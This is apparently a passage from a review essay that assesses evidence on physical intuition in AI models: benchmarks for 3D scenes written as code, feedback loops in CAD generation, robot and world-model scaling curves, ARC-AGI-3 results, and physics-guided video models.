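A model that builds one object correctly may fail on a very similar one. In VoxelCodeBench, published in April 2026, Zheng and Bordes gave models the documentation for a 3D building tool and 220 descriptions of things to make. People judged the results from four viewpoints. GPT-5 did best, producing the correct shape in 87.9% of tasks. It scored 97.5% on artistic tasks such as animals and vehicles, where many different shapes can pass as a cat, but only 66.7% on geometric tasks, where the descriptions were stricter and a prism, for example, has to have the right faces.

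GPT-5 produced a correct crescent in one task and an incorrect one in a similar task. It was just as inconsistent with domes, as was GPT-5 Chat with pentagonal prisms. Zheng and Bordes conclude that the models' success depends on small changes in wording or dimensions. Chance could also explain some of these cases, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Under either explanation, a single correct crescent is weak evidence that a model can make crescents.

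The paper also concludes that writing code that runs is much easier than getting the geometry right, but its overall scores give this only limited support. GPT-5 produced a visible object in 88.6% of tasks, and when an object appeared, its shape was nearly always right. The gap was wider for Claude 3 Opus, at 59.5% for visible objects and 45.2% for correct shapes. All eight models are older than the ones in ReWorldBench, and the judges looked at pictures, which can hide overlaps.

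### What measurements and pictures add

Engineering parts make a good test of feedback because the correct dimensions are known. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, had Claude Sonnet write code for 100 parts, from plain boxes to a shaft coupling with bolt holes. Their system works in a loop:

1. One agent turns the description into a plan with exact dimensions, and another writes the code with the help of the software's documentation.
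2. If the code fails to run, an agent uses the error message to correct it.
3. If it runs, the geometry kernel, which is the part of the software that computes solid shapes, reports the part's size, volume, number of faces and whether its surface is closed.
4. A stronger model, Claude Opus, compares these measurements and three pictures of the part with the description.
5. If it finds a fault, another agent revises the code and the loop repeats, up to five times.

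The table compares the full system with a version whose judge received no pictures and with a single attempt by Claude Sonnet alone. Overlap is the volume the part shares with the reference part, divided by the volume that either fills.

| Version | Code that ran | Median overlap | Median surface error (mm²) | Mean surface error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 28.37 |
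| Full system without pictures | 99% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The mean error fell by 97% while the median barely changed, so most of that gain came from fixing a few badly wrong parts. The judge accepted 88 of the 100 parts without geometric repair, so the improvement in median overlap probably came more from the plan and the documentation than from the repair loop.

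Pictures mattered most for the 25 hardest parts. Without them, the mean error on those parts rose from 1.42 to 49.68, because a part can have the right size and volume and still be the wrong shape.

The frame of a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) passed every check despite small gaps between its arms and the central hub. Its overlap with the reference was 0.985, the gaps were hard to see in the pictures, and the judge accepted it on the first attempt. Checks find only the kinds of fault they test for. If the gaps fully separated the arms, counting the frame's connected pieces would have revealed the fault.

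Pictures alone helped much less in ReWorldBench. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol pictures of its own scenes and had it revise them three times. The average score over 20 scenes rose only from 72.5 to 74.0, and seven scenes ended up worse than they began. The model often identified a misplaced object but then adjusted the lighting. In a courtyard scene, correcting the angle of a bench raised the score from 72.8 to 80.4, but two rounds later the score fell to 73.0, partly because objects now intersected.

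### What a physics simulation can guarantee

SoftPAT3D relies on simulation instead of asking a model to correct its code. It starts each soft object clear of the furniture and lets it fall until it comes to rest. A penalty keeps surfaces apart:

$$b(d) = -(d - \hat{d})^2 \ln\frac{d}{\hat{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two surfaces and $\hat{d}$ is 1 mm. The penalty is zero at 1 mm and grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so a cloth that starts outside a chair can't pass into it. None of the scenes from 65 prompts had an overlap.

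Not every simulator would have fixed Astra's scenes. When Shu and colleagues ran Blender's cloth simulator with the same cloth, furniture and starting positions as their own simulator, 66.2 of every 1,000 cloth edges still cut through something, and 13 of 40 soft objects ended up touching nothing.

A scene can also settle in the wrong arrangement. On 32 prompts written after the system was finished, SoftPAT3D produced 19 scenes that passed every check, including one for whether the scene matched the description. In one failure, three pillows that should have formed a row settled in a cluster. In another, a quilt covered the whole bed instead of its footboard, because the system had generated the bed as a solid block with no footboard.

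The simulation also holds the furniture in place while the cloth falls, so it can show that a blanket will rest on a chair but not that the chair would stay upright. Code-defined worlds, which some researchers propose as an alternative to video world models, have the same limitation whenever their physics engine treats objects as fixed.

### Is intuition missing, or feedback?

A 30 mm gap under a tabletop is weak evidence that a model lacks physical intuition. A person who typed coordinates without seeing the result could easily make the same mistake, even if they know that an unsupported tabletop falls. To tell a lack of intuition from a mistake in the coordinates, researchers could show a model its own finished script and ask which objects would fall, first without measurements and then with them. None of these five studies ran this test.

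The way ReWorldBench was built suggests that feedback matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code for the benchmark's 50 scenes, all of which have full scores on the physical checks. The researchers' system measured each scene, reported the faults to the model and allowed up to three rounds of revision. It also supplied solutions to earlier modelling problems and discarded scenes that still failed, so the perfect scores overstate what the model can do with feedback. They still show that the model can often correct a physical fault when told about it.

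Lack of feedback explains the fault-repair scores less convincingly, because the models had the whole scene as code, including every position, and were asked to find the faults. Most still scored 40 or less. Astra's cloth scenes also suggest a failure to check, because nearly all the scripts left out Blender's cloth simulation even though it was available.

The models may do better when physical requirements are explicit. The factory tasks gave the required clearances and aisle widths as numbers, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met all of them in 84% of layouts without feedback. The same model scored 32.8 on the physical checks in ReWorldBench's layout task, where it had to infer requirements such as that a lamp should touch the table beneath it. The tasks differ in other ways, and more than a quarter of its ReWorldBench layouts scored zero because it produced no valid program. But the contrast is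 consistent with the table example, where the calculation is simple once someone has specified that the top must touch the legs.

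## Will more scale close the gap?

With more data and larger models, robots finish more tasks and world models predict more accurately. This is weaker evidence of physical understanding than it looks, because robot scaling studies measure success at ordinary tasks and don't test whether a robot adjusts to a weight or friction it can't see. New training objectives and added structure have also improved results, in one case enough for a 16-billion-parameter video model to match one with 64 billion. Few of these gains have been tested on unfamiliar physics.

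### Four different claims

"Scale" can refer to several things in this argument, and people often use evidence for one to support another:

- **Larger models:** the same training works better in a bigger network.
- **More passive video:** the model watches more of the world without acting in it.
- **More interaction:** the model trains on more recordings of robots or people handling objects, together with the actions they took.
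- **New objectives or structure:** the model predicts something other than pixels, or has a part built specifically for physics.

The best-known argument for training larger models on more video is OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its video generator Sora. The report describes abilities that appeared in large-scale training, such as preserving people and objects while they were out of view, as "purely phenomena of scale". The evidence was mostly sample videos, including a set that visibly improved as training continued. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got some basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

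*Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) repeated the claim that object permanence had emerged from more training compute. But OpenAI ended the Sora product in April 2026 and disbanded its separate robotics team in November. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's researchers began the year assuming that the best route to robotics was to build on models like Sora. They changed their minds when general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision does not show that video training failed.

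*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, a September 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, reported that the video generator Veo 3 could do many visual tasks it had no specific training for, from outlining objects to solving simple mazes. The researchers expected video models to become general-purpose models for vision, much as language models had become general-purpose models for text.

Yann LeCun puts more weight on the training objective. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, attribute V-JEPA's success to the general approach of predicting representations instead of pixels. They also suggest that the training videos may show too few collisions and other interactions, and that learning these may require a hierarchical model. Fei-Fei Li emphasises space. In an essay quoted by ABC News, she writes that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how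 a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured.

Roboticists tend to stress physical contact. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in the same article that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and contact with the cup. Generalist, which trains robot models on recordings of people handling objects, shares this view but also believes in scale, saying that physical common sense "may, for the first time, emerge from scaling". All of these people and companies except Hebert have products or research programmes built on the approach they recommend.

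### Training on what a child sees

Garrido and colleagues suggested testing whether intuitive physics would emerge in a model trained on the kind of video an infant sees. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and compared the model's surprise scores on IntPhys 2 with those of three other models.

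| Model | Parameters | Different video in training | IntPhys 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, child's-eye video | 215 million | 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE, child's-eye video | not reported | a few hundred hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA, instructional video | 326 million | 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 654 million | over 1.73 million hours | 52% |

Su and colleagues say the child's-eye dataset is 0.01% of the volume used for leading models. By the hours in the table, it is closer to 0.03% of V-JEPA 2's training video. By either figure, training on thousands of times as much video made almost no difference to the score. An earlier abstract, *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, said that the child's-eye model "performs comparably" and concluded that larger visual datasets alone are not enough.

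The result supports less than this because IntPhys 2 was too hard for all four models. Guessing would score 50%, and models that guess will get similar scores even if one has learned far more than another, so the test could not show which model had learned more.

Chance could also produce differences of this size. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos, or 708 pairs. Even if the test used every pair and all the pairs were independent, a guessing model's score would have a standard error of

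$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{708}} \approx 1.9\%$$

If two models were both guessing, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and the best and worst models in the table are 4 points apart. The comparison also mixes the effects of data and model size, since V-JEPA 2 has three times as many parameters as the child's-eye model.

The study is evidence against the idea that a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint are enough to teach V-JEPA physics. But a child awake for 12 hours a day experiences 472 hours in about 40 days, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is far smaller than what children see. The dataset also leaves out what the child was doing. They suggest that children may learn partly by connecting their own movements with what they see, and that videos with motion-sensor readings might work better.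 The final version of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, with "may require" in the title instead of "requires".

A better comparison would use a test on which at least some of the models clearly succeed. The V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional video had scored above 70% on every property in the original IntPhys. That benchmark has its own faults, but it could have shown whether the child's-eye model had learned more or less than the model trained on instructional video.

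### What robot scaling curves measure

A scaling curve shows how a model's error or success changes with data, model size or computation. In many cases the error follows a power law, which means that it falls by the same fraction every time the data grows tenfold. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, reports this for robot training:

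$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D$ is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, and $L$ is the error in predicting the next action, measured as the difference between the model's movement and the recorded one. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better, so more data helped only when the network was large enough. Generalist's next model, GEN-1, used 500,000 hours, and the company says it still "does not solve all tasks".

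A smooth power law can still mean slow progress. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with 1 million. The tenfold increase in demonstrations reduced the gap to a perfect score by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. At that rate, raising the score from 0.58 to 0.90 would take more than a million times as many demonstrations. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows why developers also look for better data and methods.

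*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) tested the effects of data quantity and model size separately. The pretraining data came from people using handheld grippers with cameras, which is cheaper than operating robots remotely. The robots were then tested on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places and with objects that were not in the training data. With a 5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 26% without pretraining to 53% with 2,500 hours of data, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. With 20,000 hours of data, it rose from 61% for the smallest model (2.6 billion parameters) to 79% for the largest (10.5 billion).

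Other studies also found that robots succeed more often with more training data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) increased first-person human video from 100 to 50,000 hours and found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase, with larger gains in conditions unlike the training data. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that found similar trends, but warns that controlled studies are still rare. It also describes a study in which adding new environments and objects kept improving performance, but adding demonstrations in familiar environments stopped helping after a point.

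#### A scaling law for a world model

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, measured how well a world model predicts the results of a robot's actions. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with actions. The models predict internal representations, as V-JEPA 2 does. The lowest error for a given amount of training computation $C$ followed

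$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $E$ is the error that more computation would not remove, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of those with 4 and 8 billion. It also flattened out. For the real robot, $E$ was about 0.22, and the fitted error at the largest amount of computation was only about 3% higher. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models were close to saturation with their current training and data.

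Lower error also led to new abilities in a simulated kitchen:

| Task | Training computation at which models began to succeed |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | about $10^{20}$ operations |
| Move it while holding an object | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Reach around an obstacle | about $10^{21}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | about $10^{22}$ |

The pushing results are the best evidence here that scale can add a new physical skill. No model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ operations succeeded at pushing. But a push counted as a success if the object moved towards the target at all, so models did not have to predict how far a heavy or slippery object would slide.

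The benefit of scale also depended on the training objective. At first, larger models were often worse than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. Performance improved consistently with size only after the final stage of training was changed to use sharper images and make the models predict ten steps from their own output instead of two. These changes also lowered $E$, so part of the error that looked irreducible came from the training method. Scaling was predictable with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with V-JEPA 2.

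On a real robot, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 60%, 30% and 21%.

#### What the curves leave out

None of these studies plotted how well a robot adjusts to mass or friction against the amount of training data. A robot model can reduce its average error without learning to adjust, because most objects weigh about what people expect. Suppose one lift in a hundred requires a different movement because the container is unexpectedly full. A robot that always uses the usual movement still gets the other 99 right. Collecting more recordings would add more of these unusual lifts, but they would still make up 1% of the training data, and the video often wouldn't show why they required a different movement.

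To test this, researchers could train robots on increasing amounts of data and plot how often they use a suitable movement for each container in pairs that look the same but differ in weight. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most robot scaling laws also omit how quickly a robot builds up skills from its own experience. They instead describe training before deployment or extra computation during one attempt.

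### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 fell

Optimists can reply that test scores often stay low until a new generation of models arrives. Their best example is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

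In March, these models seemed unable to learn an unknown game, but within six months they could. A score near chance on IntPhys 2, or a model's failure to show that a heavier block slides less, could be just as temporary.

The setup also made a large difference. In September, the same GPT-6 Astra model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, recovering nearly all of the 37 points it had missed on the standard setup. Most of its apparent failures therefore came from how the test handled its memory. Scores on physics tests also depend on the setup, and better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's score on Physics-IQ.

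### Do puzzle skills carry over to physics?

The ARC-AGI-3 result would be more relevant if solving puzzles also made a model better at predicting physical events. The skills overlap, since trying moves to discover a game's hidden rule is a little like lifting a carton to find out whether it is full. But a game has exact rules and a limited set of moves, while a robot has to estimate distances and forces, and it may drop the carton before it can tell whether it is full.

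Researchers have tested GPT-6 Astra on both abstract puzzles and scenes written as code, which allows a rough comparison. With the adapter, it scored nearly perfectly on the puzzles, but it still left furniture hovering above the floor in the scenes.

Astra's robot results are more encouraging. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with striking results after five iterations. On Nvidia's RoboLab-120 benchmark, Astra scored 74.8%, compared with 51% for specialised robot policies, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026). Astra used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to get that score, but it still scored 66.3% when it generated the actions directly.

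Astra succeeded less consistently when the task required precise contact. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article attributes the failures to weak control of contact and force, though inaccurate vision or an imprecise arm could also cause them. Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, and the robot ran for only five seconds.

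Astra may also be able to use its reasoning to get physical predictions from another program. 虎嗅 describes a case in which a researcher gave Astra video and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene, worked out physical parameters and put everything into MuJoCo, a physics engine. The engine could then calculate contacts that Astra would otherwise have had to predict.

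None of this isolates the effect of puzzle skill, because Astra was a new model that improved in many ways at once. A proper test would compare many models' ARC-AGI-3 scores with their errors on the same physical predictions, after accounting for general ability.

### Physics rewards and internal states for video models

Some researchers try to improve the physics of video models without making them much larger. One method is a physics reward, a score for how plausible a video is according to another model. WMReward uses V-JEPA 2 as that model. It can steer a video as it is generated or pick the best of several finished videos. GEOPHYS raised the Physics-IQ score of the generator MAGI-1 by 14.5 points just by selecting among its videos.

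Selecting from a set of candidate videos can't produce a correct one if they are all wrong, and any faults in the scorer affect the choice. Hristov and colleagues' results suggest that a reward based on V-JEPA 2's error, for example, could favour a video in which a ball passes through a solid platform.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry*, from October 2026, changes the generator itself. It adds a small internal state, called a registry, that holds a forecast of the scene:

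1. V-JEPA receives the first frame and predicts representations of seven later moments.
2. The generator places the first frame's representation and these forecasts in eight slots beside the noisy video.
3. The slots and the video pass through the same layers, so each can influence the other.
4. During training, an extra objective pushes the slots towards V-JEPA's representation of what really happened next.

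In a controlled comparison, a model given ordinary further training scored 41.3 on Physics-IQ Verified. Adding the slots without the extra objective raised the score to 45.0, while applying a similar objective directly to the video, without slots, raised it only to 41.8. The full method, which combines the slots with an objective for them, scored 51.2, much higher than either did alone.

But the models in this comparison were trained on the centre camera's recordings of the 66 Physics-IQ experiments and tested on the left and right cameras' recordings of the same experiments. The test therefore measured only whether the method worked from a new angle, and didn't cover new physical events.

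A second experiment was stricter because the training data excluded Physics-IQ videos. The registry added only 0.45% to the parameter count of the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano and raised its score from 37.3 to 43.6. The unmodified 64-billion-parameter version scored 42.7. The 0.9-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so the smaller model roughly matched one four times its size.

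Some of Nano's gain may have come from the new training videos. In a control, ordinary training on those videos barely changed the score of the smaller 5-billion-parameter Wan model, which suggests that they were not the main cause of that model's gain. The registry itself added only 1.5 points to that model, compared with 6.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan.

The registry can also choose between ten candidate videos before they are finished, which added another 1.7 to 5.4 points. Oddly, it picks the candidate whose internal state has moved furthest from V-JEPA's original forecast. One possible reason is that a forecast from a single still frame underestimates how much will happen, so a large departure may indicate that the event takes place in the video.

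### Adding physics to robots

*PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecasting module to a VLA. The module turns what the vision-language model has extracted from the camera images into a few "physical tokens", which the policy uses along with the usual information to choose the robot's movements. In training, the tokens are used to predict future colour images, depth and motion, with help from a frozen video model. The robot runs without the video model, which avoids the delay of generating video.

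The policy succeeded in 99.3% of attempts on LIBERO and 89.9% on the harder LIBERO-Plus. It scored 81.5% on SimplerEnv and 93.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, two other simulated benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite Xu's finding that VLAs don't reliably adjust to mass as a reason for building the module, but these results don't show that the module solves that problem. LIBERO-Plus, for example, does not vary mass or friction. The policy also trained on about 34,000 hours of robot, handheld-gripper and simulated data, which could explain much of its success. Running Xu's test of full and empty containers on PDRVLA, with and without the module, would show more directly whether the module helps the policy adjust to mass.

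*NeoWorld-3* (Soong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the physics to a conventional engine, MuJoCo. The system uses camera images of a real scene to write a program that reconstructs it in the engine. Coding agents decide on the structure, such as a cabinet with three drawers, and numerical fitting sets the dimensions by comparing the reconstruction with the images. After each build, the system checks for open surfaces, overlapping or unsupported objects, and parts that collide as a door or drawer moves. It repairs what it can and sends the remaining faults back to the agents.

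These checks addressed several faults common in scenes written as code. On a test of single objects, 99.1% of NeoWorld-3's results had closed surfaces, compared with 69.8% for the next-best system. An engine needs a closed surface to compute solid contact and an object's volume.

The researchers also used the reconstructed scenes to control a real robot. A coding agent wrote a program for each task, tried it in the simulation and corrected it, and the robot ran it after brief adjustment. The robot succeeded in 52.5% of attempts, compared with 12.5% for π0.5. Neither system had demonstrations of the tasks. NeoWorld-3 had advantages that π0.5 may have lacked, including a depth camera, a fresh scan before each grasp, and estimates of contact force from the robot's motor currents. The comparison supports the whole approach but doesn't show how much the physics engine contributed.

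A physics engine applies the same laws in every new scene, while a learned video model may not. But the engine's predictions still depend on having the right masses and friction values, which are often impossible to infer from images alone.

### Which gains reach unfamiliar physics

Most of the measured gains apply to new scenes with familiar physics, as in the stricter experiment with the registry and the robot trials in new homes. Larger models can also help here. The bigger Wan2.2 did twice as well as the smaller one on *Principia*. Rewarded trial and error made a vision-language model nearly perfect at centring one cube, but the skill did not transfer to a very similar task.

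Gains on physical values outside the training range are rarer. Kang and colleagues gave their small video models up to a hundred times as much data, but predictions for speeds outside that range did not consistently improve. In the lamp experiment, Wan handled lengths outside its lamp training, while models without general video pretraining often failed. This is good evidence that passive video can help a model extend a physical law to new values, although Wan first needed training on thousands of clips of lamps with different lengths.

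The clearest gains in handling mass and friction came when training varied the hidden property and the robot could sense it. Practicing in simulation with varied weights and friction helped Wu and colleagues' robot move heavy objects much more reliably when it also had a sense of touch.
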